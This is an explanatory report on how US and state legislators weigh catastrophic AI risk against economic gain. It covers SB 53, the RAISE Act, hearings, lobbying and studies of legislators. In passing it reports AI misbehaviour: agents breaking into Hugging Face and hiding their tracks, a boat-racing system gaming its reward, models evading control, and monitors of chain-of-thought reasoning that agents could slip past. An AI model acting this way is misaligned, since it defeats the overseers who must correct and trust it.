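# How legislators weigh catastrophic AI risk against economic gain, and whether to fund safety research

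## What legislators are asked to weigh

Artificial intelligence (AI) may bring large economic gains, but some people who build it believe it could also cause disasters. Legislators who write rules for AI or fund safety research have to decide how much money, growth and strategic advantage to risk now for protection against a catastrophe that may never happen. They have almost no past AI catastrophes to count, unlike with floods and car crashes.

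On 16 July 2025, a committee of the California State Assembly faced that choice when it considered Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). The bill would make the developers of the largest AI models publish their plans for preventing catastrophe and report serious incidents to the state. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, had also agreed to add yearly outside audits from 2030. All of these measures would cost money, and their benefits were much less certain. The staff analysis for the hearing, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), states that a model of this kind "could help cure disease or design the next pandemic", but gives no probability for the pandemic.

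If legislators act early on thin evidence, the rule they pass may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for better evidence, AI may advance so suddenly that they have no time to prepare. The staff call this the "evidence dilemma", a term they took from the International AI Safety Report, which nearly 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

The decision depends heavily on the missing probability. Suppose a rule costs companies $10 million a year. Counting only money, it breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of a billion-dollar disaster by one percentage point. A member who thinks it cuts that chance from 5% to 2% should vote yes, while one who thinks the chance was only one in ten thousand to begin with should vote no, even if the rule would work perfectly. If the disaster would also kill people, or would be a thousand times as costly, a far smaller reduction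 would justify the same expense.

Policymakers can accept that the danger is real and still reject a bill meant to address it. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by Wiener that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Newsom agreed that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. But he objected that the bill was not based on empirical analysis of where AI was heading, that smaller models might be just as dangerous as the ones it covered, and that it could curtail useful innovation.

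### Catastrophe, everyday harm, growth and rivalry

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to mass death, enormous damage or a lasting loss of human control. Everyday harms, which are already happening, include fraud, lost jobs, biased decisions and injury to children. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection distinguished the two, listing deepfakes, bias, privacy violations and displaced workers among the harms already having real effects, and describing large-scale malicious use and loss of control as "less-established". Legislators can hear testimony from people hurt by everyday harms, but not from victims of a future pandemic. A rule that addresses one kind of harm may also do nothing about the other. For example, requiring a developer to publish a plan for preventing bioweapons doesn't help someone who has lost a job.

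Economic gain covers what AI might add to people's lives and incomes, and so what a rule might take away. California's legislators wrote some of the hoped-for benefits into SB 53 itself, naming medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science. Industry groups concentrated on the loss. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association told reporters that the bill "risks stifling frontier model development without adequately improving safety", according to States Newsroom's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). Lekas makes two objections, that the bill could hold back development and that it would do too little for safety, and a legislator can accept one without the other.

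Who pays also matters. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, roughly five to eight companies fall under SB 53, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The direct cost of compliance therefore falls on a few very large firms. Any delay in releasing their models would also affect the businesses that build on them.

Advantage over rival countries is different from economic growth, though the two are often grouped together. If AI made the United States and China richer at the same rate, both would gain but neither would pull ahead. A small delay in AI development might reduce income only slightly but still matter a good deal to someone who thinks their country's lead is narrow. The Trump administration has built its AI policy around winning a race with China, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the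 Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

A single AI system can affect several of the considerations legislators weigh. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. That ability is very valuable to a country's defenders and equally valuable to its attackers. According to CSIS, the White House, which had opposed most AI regulation, then briefly considered government review of such models before release. In June it settled on a voluntary scheme.

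### The technology in plain words

SB 53 concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which only a handful of companies make. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators use the amount of computing that went into training as a stand-in. During training, a developer adjusts a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The legal threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations. This measure is rough because a dangerous model may need less computing as training becomes more efficient, and the legislature conceded in the act that smaller developers might one day pose catastrophic risks too.

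An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. It might create files, act on websites or hand parts of a job to other agents. It can therefore cause harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice usually does harm only if a person acts on it.

Safety research is research into making AI systems do what people intend and detecting when they do not. This takes work because a system can do what its designers reward rather than what they want, as in an early case described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was developing a system that taught itself to play a boat-racing game by scoring points. It learned to circle in a harbour, hitting other boats and catching fire, because this scored more points than winning the race.

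Anyone watching the screen could see that failure. A fault in a model that writes software or gives medical advice may be much harder to spot from outside. Interpretability is the part of safety research that studies a model's internal workings to explain why it behaves as it does, whereas an ordinary test records only what it did. It has support well beyond those who favour regulation. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for investment in interpretability, though CSIS found few concrete details of how the administration would carry out such plans. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests advanced models.

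### What counts as a catastrophe in law

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The final text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes:

- more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or
- property damaged or lost to a value above $1 billion.

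The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Summaries often shorten the first outcome to fifty deaths, as Brookings does, but serious injuries count equally.

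New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) now has the same thresholds and list of conduct as California's act, according to the text of New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 people, and comparisons from that year, such as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), still show the old figure. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill too broad and vague. She signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They bring the act into line with California's and take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

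The legal term "catastrophic risk" covers both an accident with fifty-one serious injuries, the toll of a bad train crash, and human extinction, which several hundred AI experts and company heads have publicly called a risk worth global priority. So a witness who calls catastrophic risk "likely" and another who calls it "remote" may have different disasters in mind. The statutes don't resolve this, because they set a number for severity but leave probability to judgement with the phrase "foreseeable and material".

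The definition also excludes some large harms. A fraud that takes $1,000 from each of two million people costs $2 billion, but it is hard to describe as a single incident if it consists of two million separate calls. The draft before the Assembly committee in July 2025 had also covered a "scheme, or course of conduct", which might have included such a fraud. That draft also counted helping with a cyberattack. On a plain reading, the enacted version does not cover a hacker who directs a model step by step, however large the damage. New York also specifies that a fall in share value is not a loss of property, so a market crash alone cannot reach the billion-dollar threshold.

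Both states exclude information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form. This follows advice in the expert report that Newsom commissioned after his veto, which told policymakers to consider marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what earlier tools, such as search engines, already made possible. The EU's approach covers more kinds of harm, CSIS notes, including disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm.

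### Hearings, markups and money

California committees can hear witnesses, amend a bill and vote on it in one sitting. Congress usually holds hearings and roundtables separately from the meetings where members amend bills and vote on them. A hearing is a formal session, usually public and on the record, in which members question witnesses in short timed turns. A roundtable is less formal and often closed to the public. Members and experts talk openly there, without time limits, but outsiders may never learn what they said.

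Committee members amend a bill and vote on sending it forward in a session called a markup. In June 2026 the House Science Committee marked up ten AI bills. One would require a federal agency to write voluntary guidelines for preparing government data to train AI. Members added a requirement that the guidelines respect privacy law and then approved the bill 29 to 0, according to the House Science Committee Republicans. House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* records that Representative Valerie Foushee offered an amendment to another bill and withdrew it, which lets a member raise a point without losing a vote. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2026) scheduled 29 bills, including one on AI data centres and families' energy costs, for a single session starting at 5 p.m., and with that many bills members have to do most of their weighing beforehand.

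An authorization permits a programme and may suggest its size, but legislators must also pass an appropriation to provide the money. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023), a guide from Congress's research service, explains that Congress can authorize a programme and then fund it at a lower level or not at all, even when the authorization specifies "not less than" a certain sum. The agency generally cannot make up the difference with money meant for other purposes, yet its legal duties remain. An authorization of $100 million for safety research therefore does not guarantee any funding. Similarly, under the July 2025 draft of SB 53, CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, would start only once the legislature had appropriated funds for it.

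Federal law can also override state law on the same subject, which is called preemption. Members of Congress who vote for a national AI rule may therefore be voting to override California's and New York's AI rules.

### Timeline, 2023 to 2027

- Spring 2023: Senate committees hold their first AI hearings since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testifies on 16 May.
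- September 2023: Senators begin a series of closed roundtables, the AI Insight Forums.
- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI safety.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit.
- September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- June 2025: New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act.
- July 2025: Congress drops a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
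- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- December 2025: President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws. Hochul signs the RAISE Act.
- March 2026: The White House publishes recommendations for a federal AI law. Hochul signs the final RAISE Act.
- April 2026: Anthropic restricts the release of Mythos.
- June 2026: The White House creates a voluntary scheme for government access to models before release. The House Science Committee marks up ten AI bills.
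- July 2026: The FRONTIER Act, a bill for federal oversight of frontier AI, enters the House and goes to committee, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress, with at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats, according to Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*.
- January 2027: Democrats take control of the House and Senate.

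## Who gives legislators their evidence

Few members of Congress have built or tested an AI model, so members who want to estimate the chance of a disaster have to rely on someone else's judgement. The committee chair picks the subject of a hearing and the chair's staff invite most of the witnesses, which gives the staff a good deal of influence over whose judgement members hear. The rules of both chambers let the minority party call its own witnesses on at least one day if it asks before the hearing ends. In practice, the two parties usually share a single panel, and in the House the majority often chooses three of the four witnesses.

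Committees normally have to give only a week's public notice of a hearing. This short notice favours people who can reach Washington quickly and explain a technical subject on camera. Large AI companies employ staff to arrange this, while a clerk who lost a job to software has no such help. British select committees partly avoid the problem by opening most inquiries with a public call for written evidence, so people can contribute without an invitation.

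Time limits then restrict what members can learn from the witnesses they have. In the House, each member gets five minutes for questions and answers until everyone who wants a turn has had one. Senate committees set their own limits, commonly five or seven minutes. If a member asks four witnesses how likely an AI catastrophe is, each has about a minute to reply, which leaves little time to explain what they mean by "catastrophe" or how they arrived at a number. The next member may ask about deepfakes instead of following up. A witness who doesn't want to answer can also talk until the time runs out.

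House rules let a committee have chosen members or staff question a witness beyond the usual five-minute turns, for up to an hour in total. Members can also send a company written questions. In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about its AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, and set a deadline of 1 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). He called it reckless that OpenAI had continued testing after detecting the behaviour. Sixteen questions would not fit into a five-minute turn, but lawyers can draft written replies, and a senator who finds one evasive has to write again and wait.

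### Three meetings outside the hearing room

In a closed meeting, a legislator can ask a basic question without looking foolish on television, and an executive can admit doubts that might move the share price. But outsiders can't compare what people say there with what they later say in public.

The largest experiment with this format was the Senate's AI Insight Forums. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, and three colleagues from both parties held nine of them between September and December 2023. More than 60 senators came to the first, on 13 September, to hear the heads of the biggest technology companies alongside union leaders, civil rights advocates and researchers.

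Even without cameras, each guest had just three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, according to Fortune (2023). Elon Musk and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, raised the risk of human extinction. Mark Zuckerberg talked about whether companies should release their models openly, and IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed the licensing of AI developers, which other companies favoured. Independent assessments of AI systems seemed to have broad support. All of this comes from one attendee, who spoke anonymously because of the forum's rules. Nobody outside could find out who supported the assessments or whether they meant compulsory ones, and those details would determine how much such a rule cost and how much protection it gave.

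Hawley refused to attend. Fortune (2023) reported the next day that he objected to treating advice from "the biggest monopolists in the world" as a breakthrough. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked why the press could not come in. Mike Capps, who runs the AI company Howso and took part in a later forum, defended the closed format. He told Fortune (2023) that it kept the discussion focused and informed, that the senators went straight to the problem of explaining what AI systems do, and that about 80 congressional staff were taking notes. Capps's approval is unsurprising because he was a guest, but the presence of staff still matters because they draft the bills and write the questions.

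In May 2024 Schumer's group published a policy roadmap that recommended a large increase in federal spending on AI research and left most of the rule-making to the committees. The forums gave senators a shared list of subjects but did not settle how strict a safety law should be, and more than two years later senators were still negotiating one.

On 16 April 2026, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a much smaller meeting, a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", with AI executives, academics and people deploying AI in large companies. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) quotes members and experts by name, so the meeting was not secret. Elsewhere in the Capitol that day, members were debating surveillance powers and the war with Iran.

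The roundtable's members discussed a wide range of subjects. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, worried about federal employees typing sensitive data into chatbots. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether to outlaw AI pornography that uses a real person's likeness. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let US forces use lethal force. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised the use of AI in the Iran war and the energy AI consumes. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, opened by praising the industry and later asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

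Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said he didn't think AI would kill us, but he also wanted serious government funding for safety research. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official now at the AI Policy Network, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress neglected national security. Spencer Overton, a law professor, reminded members that constituents expected Congress, not companies, to protect them.

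This is a better range of views than many hearings have, and a Republican veteran could ask about human extinction without anyone treating the question as strange. But a member trying to judge the risk would also need Atkinson's reasons, and the account on Min's site gives only his conclusion. A hearing transcript would include anything else he said. The account also doesn't mention any proposal that the members agreed to pursue. The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Maxwell Frost, said he had no faith in Congress to put sensible safeguards in place.

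Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont who had already introduced a bill to pause AI development, chose a narrower group for his private briefing on 16 September 2026. He invited senators of both parties to a one-hour session on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI, according to Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*. The guests were:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research underlies modern AI and who now warns about its dangers
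- Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI
- Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

Sanders's invitation letter also pointed to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, took the dangers seriously. Before the briefing, Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that no one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak.

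Most of what the public knows about the hour comes from what Hinton said afterwards. He told reporters that Congress had perhaps a year, and not much longer, to put safeguards in place, according to *안전장치 시한 고작 1년?* (이, 2026), a Korean report that relays NBC News. His reason was that AI had begun to design better AI. He compared the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents also tried to hide their tracks, to a small Chernobyl. House members attended as well as senators. Without a record of the session, nobody can tell whether a senator challenged the one-year deadline or what Hinton replied.

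Five months before the September briefing, on 29 April, Sanders held a public panel on the same subject with Tegmark, the computer scientist David Krueger and two Chinese scholars, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* reported that all four thought prominent warnings about extinction were not overstated. The panel was at least as one-sided as the briefing, but critics could answer it. Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, published a full transcript, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard.

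There is little sign that the September briefing changed many positions. A week later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to create a federal agency for advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The briefing can't have prompted the ban, because Sanders had already announced it on 3 September (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Tegmark told Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, that he thought lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously. But he was one of the speakers, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks on a separate bipartisan safety bill had stalled by 29 September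 and that it was unclear whether senators would introduce one before the election.

### Who testified at the Senate's AI hearings

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six public hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings covered general rules for AI, journalism, election deepfakes and the accounts of former insiders. Together they had 21 witnesses and lasted 15 hours.

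Leach first sorted the witnesses by the interest each represented. She then grouped passages of testimony, mostly about three lines long, into themes, and wrote notes as she went on how speakers understood AI. Her labels give this count:

| Background | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry and another field | 3 |
| Formerly in the technology industry | 2 |
| Academia, with no technology industry label | 4 |
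| Media companies and trade groups | 3 |
| Government | 1 |

Leach writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", and at one point gives the share as ten of sixteen, but she lists 21 people. Only eight of the 21 (38%) came purely from the industry. Including people who also have another affiliation raises the count to 11 (52%), and including former employees and board members raises it to 13 (62%).

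The breakdown by hearing supports her concern better than the total does. At the first three hearings, which dealt with how to regulate AI in general, seven of the nine witnesses had a link to the industry. At the hearing on journalism, senators heard from media executives, and no witness had such a link. So the industry was best represented at the hearings where senators discussed rules that would bind it most directly.

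Someone's employer is still a poor guide to what they will say. Yoshua Bengio, whom Leach classes as both academic and industry, had signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of more powerful models. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, and Helen Toner, a former member of its board, appeared at a hearing meant to bring out what insiders knew, so it would be misleading to count them as speaking for the industry. Stuart Russell, an academic at the University of California, Berkeley, made one of the most extravagant claims about benefits, putting the value of AI that matches human abilities at $14 quadrillion or more. He had signed the same letter as Bengio.

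Leach found that senators repeated three ideas from industry witnesses, including that AI will bring tremendous benefits. Sam Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI hoped to build tools that might one day help to cure cancer, but that its current systems could not. At the second hearing the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. This matters for weighing benefits against risks, because a hoped-for benefit had started to look like an established one.

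Another idea was that nobody can stop AI. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, used the same image. If members accept this, they will see little point in asking whether slower development would be worthwhile. Leach calls the remaining idea AI nationalism, the belief that American companies advance American values and that heavy regulation is foreign to those values. Rijul Gupta, who runs a deepfake-detection company, warned against the Chinese model of regulation, and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, wanted AI to strengthen open markets and democracy.

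It is harder to show whether senators learned these ideas from the industry. Booker made his remark about the genie at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Dally did not testify until the third, that September. Coons also spoke at the first hearing, long before Gupta appeared at the fifth. The senators may have picked up the ideas from other company witnesses, the news or earlier debates about technology. Testing Leach's account would require comparing what each senator said before and after hearing from companies.

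The study has one author, who selected and interpreted the passages herself. She reports no second reader coding the same text, and no count of how often each idea came up or was challenged. She was also looking for understandings that rested on industry framings or on faith in technological progress, so it isn't surprising that she found some. Another reader might take Blumenthal's comment on a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", as a forecast about a commercial "gold rush" rather than a belief that nobody could stop it. That year, he and Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed an independent body to license developers of advanced models. Two of the six hearings were about harms to journalism and elections, which complicates her argument that talk of future benefits crowded out present harms.

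### What only the companies can see

A committee that kept industry witnesses out would lose facts that no one else has. Outsiders can test a model after its release, but only the company knows how it trained the model, what went wrong in internal tests, which safeguards it considered and dropped, and what it plans to build next. After the Hugging Face incident, senators of both parties sent OpenAI separate demands for information, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). They had little choice but to ask OpenAI, because it owned the agents and most of the records. Altman's refusal to testify that month deprived them of more information than the absence of an outside critic would have.

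Companies also disagree with one another, which can make their testimony more informative than Leach's account suggests. At the first Insight Forum, for example, Krishna opposed licensing. A senator who heard only from companies that favoured licences might have thought the industry was united, or missed the possibility that licences would suit the firms best able to afford them. Executives also sometimes speak against their own interest. Altman told senators that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

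But a company's inside knowledge covers only some of the questions legislators face. An engineer can report how often a model evaded its controls in testing, but that doesn't qualify them to decide how much economic growth the country should give up to make evasion rarer. A company's chief executive can't give a disinterested estimate of what a rule would cost, since the company gains if legislators believe the cost is high. Legislators can use company witnesses more safely if they ask them for test results, incident records and dates, and put the questions about trade-offs to a wider group.

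Former employees and outside investigators can check part of what a company says. Saunders could describe OpenAI from the inside without answering to its management, but a former employee's knowledge goes out of date in a field that changes by the month. Cotra had studied a particular incident, so senators could ask her what the agents did and how she knew, as well as what she feared. Such an investigator still depends on the records the company agrees to share.

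### Drafts, lobbying and campaign money

Much of the evidence that shapes a bill never comes up in a hearing. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September 2026 AI companies and advocacy groups were giving congressional staff comments on an unreleased bipartisan safety bill. This lets both groups fix errors early, but the public may see a bill only after someone has removed a clause, with no record of who asked for the change or what evidence they offered.

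Some of the industry's most direct access to legislators comes through one-to-one meetings. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman and Sanders met privately for an hour in the summer of 2026, so Sanders had heard from the industry even though his briefing left it out. At the end of September, House Speaker Mike Johnson joined President Trump, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Musk and Zuckerberg at a White House event on AI. Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

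Federal law requires lobbyists to disclose their spending every quarter. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Totals for "AI lobbying" are much less reliable. Each company reports one sum and a list of subjects, so the reports don't show how much of Meta's lobbying budget went to AI rather than privacy or tax. Adding up the full budgets of all the companies that mentioned AI gives a total that is far too high. The reports also leave out most advertising. When Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws in June 2025, a group funded by Meta announced a "seven-figure ad buy" in support, according to *Washington is waking up to AGI* in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Congress dropped the ban after opposition from several Republicans, including Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas.

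Both sides of the argument over regulation also raised money for the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It opposes strict state rules and favours a light national framework. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. The side against strict rules therefore started with about five times as much, though these are opening sums, not totals for the election. AI companies or their investors paid for much of both campaigns, so voters and legislators could hear industry-funded arguments on each side.

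This money can influence a member's vote without changing their mind about the evidence. A member who privately believes a witness's warning may still vote against a bill to avoid a million dollars of hostile advertising. Someone reading the hearing transcript would then look for a flaw in the testimony, even though the threat of advertising explained the vote.

### Recognising a one-sided record

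Unanimity on a disputed question is a warning sign if the organisers could have invited a qualified person who disagrees, though the panel may still be right. All four of Sanders's panellists in April 2026 agreed that the extinction warnings were justified. In May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on AI competition with four witnesses, all senior executives of AI, chip or cloud companies, so nobody from outside the industry was there to object. The blogger thezvi, a critic, jokingly summed up the hearing's message in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* as "America. Innovation. Race. Beat China." The organisers of both events could easily have invited a qualified person who disagreed.

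Witness lists can also leave out the people who would be harmed if the witnesses were wrong. Leach's list includes no trade union and nobody who appeared as a person harmed by AI. Sanders's September briefing had no one from a business that a pause would hurt. Either omission can make the harm on one side of the trade-off look smaller than it is, even if everything the witnesses say is true.

Witnesses' funding is harder to see than their job titles. House rules require non-government witnesses to disclose related federal grants and payments from foreign governments, but witnesses can leave out a think tank's corporate donors or an advocacy group's wealthy donors. Members can ask about these donors to decide which claims to check first, though the answer doesn't refute the testimony.

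Claims about AI's dangers can change as people repeat them, just as a claim about its benefits changed between Altman's "aren't yet capable" and Blumenthal's list of uses. Hinton said that Congress had perhaps a year, and a legislator who heard this second-hand might repeat it as a fixed deadline. Staff can catch such changes by checking the original words, if someone wrote them down.

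## How much technical understanding changes the judgement

A member of Congress can read all of a witness's testimony and still not understand it. In March 2023, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, told the House Oversight Committee that the country lacked the laws, public education and government expertise to manage AI. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) recalled that warning in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, as Democrats prepared to take over the Senate. Members don't need to have all of the missing expertise themselves, because advisers can answer some of their questions.

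An adviser can find out how a company trained a model, or whether a test had enough trials to support its result. The member still has to understand what a claim covers, whether the witness measured it or guessed it, and what it means for the vote. Suppose a witness says that a monitoring system catches 95% of an AI agent's attempts to break its rules. A statistician can check the arithmetic, but the member needs to understand that the figure depends on which attempts the testers tried, and that the system still misses one attempt in twenty. Statistics alone can't determine whether that is acceptable given how useful the agent is to hospitals or banks, so the member, whom voters elected to make such judgements, has to decide.

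Some members of Congress would rather leave AI to others. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone within the decade. The senior Democrat on one congressional committee, speaking anonymously, said "I think he's wrong" and added that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). The same lawmaker thought it would be a waste for their staff to learn much about AI if a special committee could do that work instead.

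Coxon may well be wrong. But the lawmaker objected to how extreme the prediction sounded, and that objection would apply equally to an accurate warning of an extreme danger. Someone who knows nothing about AI, and has no adviser who does, has little else to judge the warning by.

### An experiment on 7,300 legislative offices

Legislators receive much of their advice about AI in unsolicited emails. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested what makes legislators pay attention to it. In late 2021, the two political scientists worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Each email offered information and an invitation to a webinar on AI that December. They registered their study plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

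They wrote six versions of the email and assigned them at random. The versions combined three kinds of content with two ways of framing the issue:

| Content | Economic and competitive frame | Social and ethical frame |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | A story, such as growing competition between the US and China | A story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error |
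| Expert information | Neutral facts, with a fact sheet | Neutral facts, with a fact sheet |
| Control | Background on the think tank and a link to its website | Background on the think tank and a link to its website |

The researchers then counted link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and narratives raised it by 34%. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had engaged with the control email, about 128 would have engaged with the expert information and 134 with the narrative. The result counts against the belief that legislators facing a technical subject will mainly want technical information. It doesn't show that narratives work better than expert information, because Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective.

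The ethical frame drew as much engagement as the economic one, and Schiff and Schiff write in a later summary that this held in both parties. Advocates could therefore get legislators' attention without presenting AI as a race or a source of growth.

Legislatures with full-time staff and long sessions engaged much more than those that meet for about a month a year. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI also engaged more. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma, since the legislatures with the least access to information probably need it most but are the hardest to reach.

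Random assignment makes the comparison between the emails convincing, and the study included almost everyone in the group, which few experiments on politicians do. But a click shows only that someone in the office, possibly an assistant, was interested enough to open a link. Clicks, registrations and attendance can't show whether a legislator understood the material, remembered it or voted differently because of it. An inaccurate story might have drawn as many clicks as a true one, because readers click before they can check. The study also took place a year before ChatGPT was released, when most legislators had less reason to hold a view on AI.

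The wrongful arrest story can draw a legislator's attention to facial recognition without improving their judgement of it. They learn that the technology can lead the police to jail an innocent man. To decide whether the police should use it, they also need to know how often it makes such errors, how often witnesses make them without it, and how many crimes it helps to solve. The story can prompt them to open a fact sheet with those numbers, or it can leave them feeling that they already know enough.

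Other email trials show that a click may have little to do with the topic of the email. Researchers at Penn State sent fact sheets on COVID-19, police violence and domestic violence to state legislators and to state and federal staff. *Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* reports that, in four randomised trials, two methods most often raised engagement. One was putting the legislator's name or district in the subject line, which adds nothing to their understanding of the topic, and the other was choosing recipients by committee.

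A field experiment by the political scientist Adam Zelizer came closer to measuring judgement. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) noted that theories of lobbying and committees assume that information changes legislators' positions, but that there was little direct evidence of this. He therefore briefed about 75 members of a Southern state legislature in person. Each legislator's briefings covered four bills, chosen at random from 16 real ones, as he explains in the Niskanen Center's *policymakers follow informed expertise*. He could then compare the positions of members briefed on a bill with those of members who were not.

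According to the Niskanen Center, lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues and follow them when those colleagues change their minds. If the same happens in Congress, a few well-informed members could improve the votes of many others. But Zelizer's study covered ordinary state bills, and cues are most useful when the informed members agree with one another.

### "Minus 12 months"

On 30 September 2026, a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, replied "Minus 12 months", meaning it had happened a year earlier. Liu (2026) reported the exchange in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI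 Hack*.

Many current models write out intermediate steps before answering or acting. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. It may contain partial results for an arithmetic problem, or an agent's description of which files to open and why. If an agent is about to cheat on a task, the plan often appears there first. A person can read the text, but agents produce so much of it that developers usually have another AI model read it instead. That model can raise an alarm or stop the agent before it acts.

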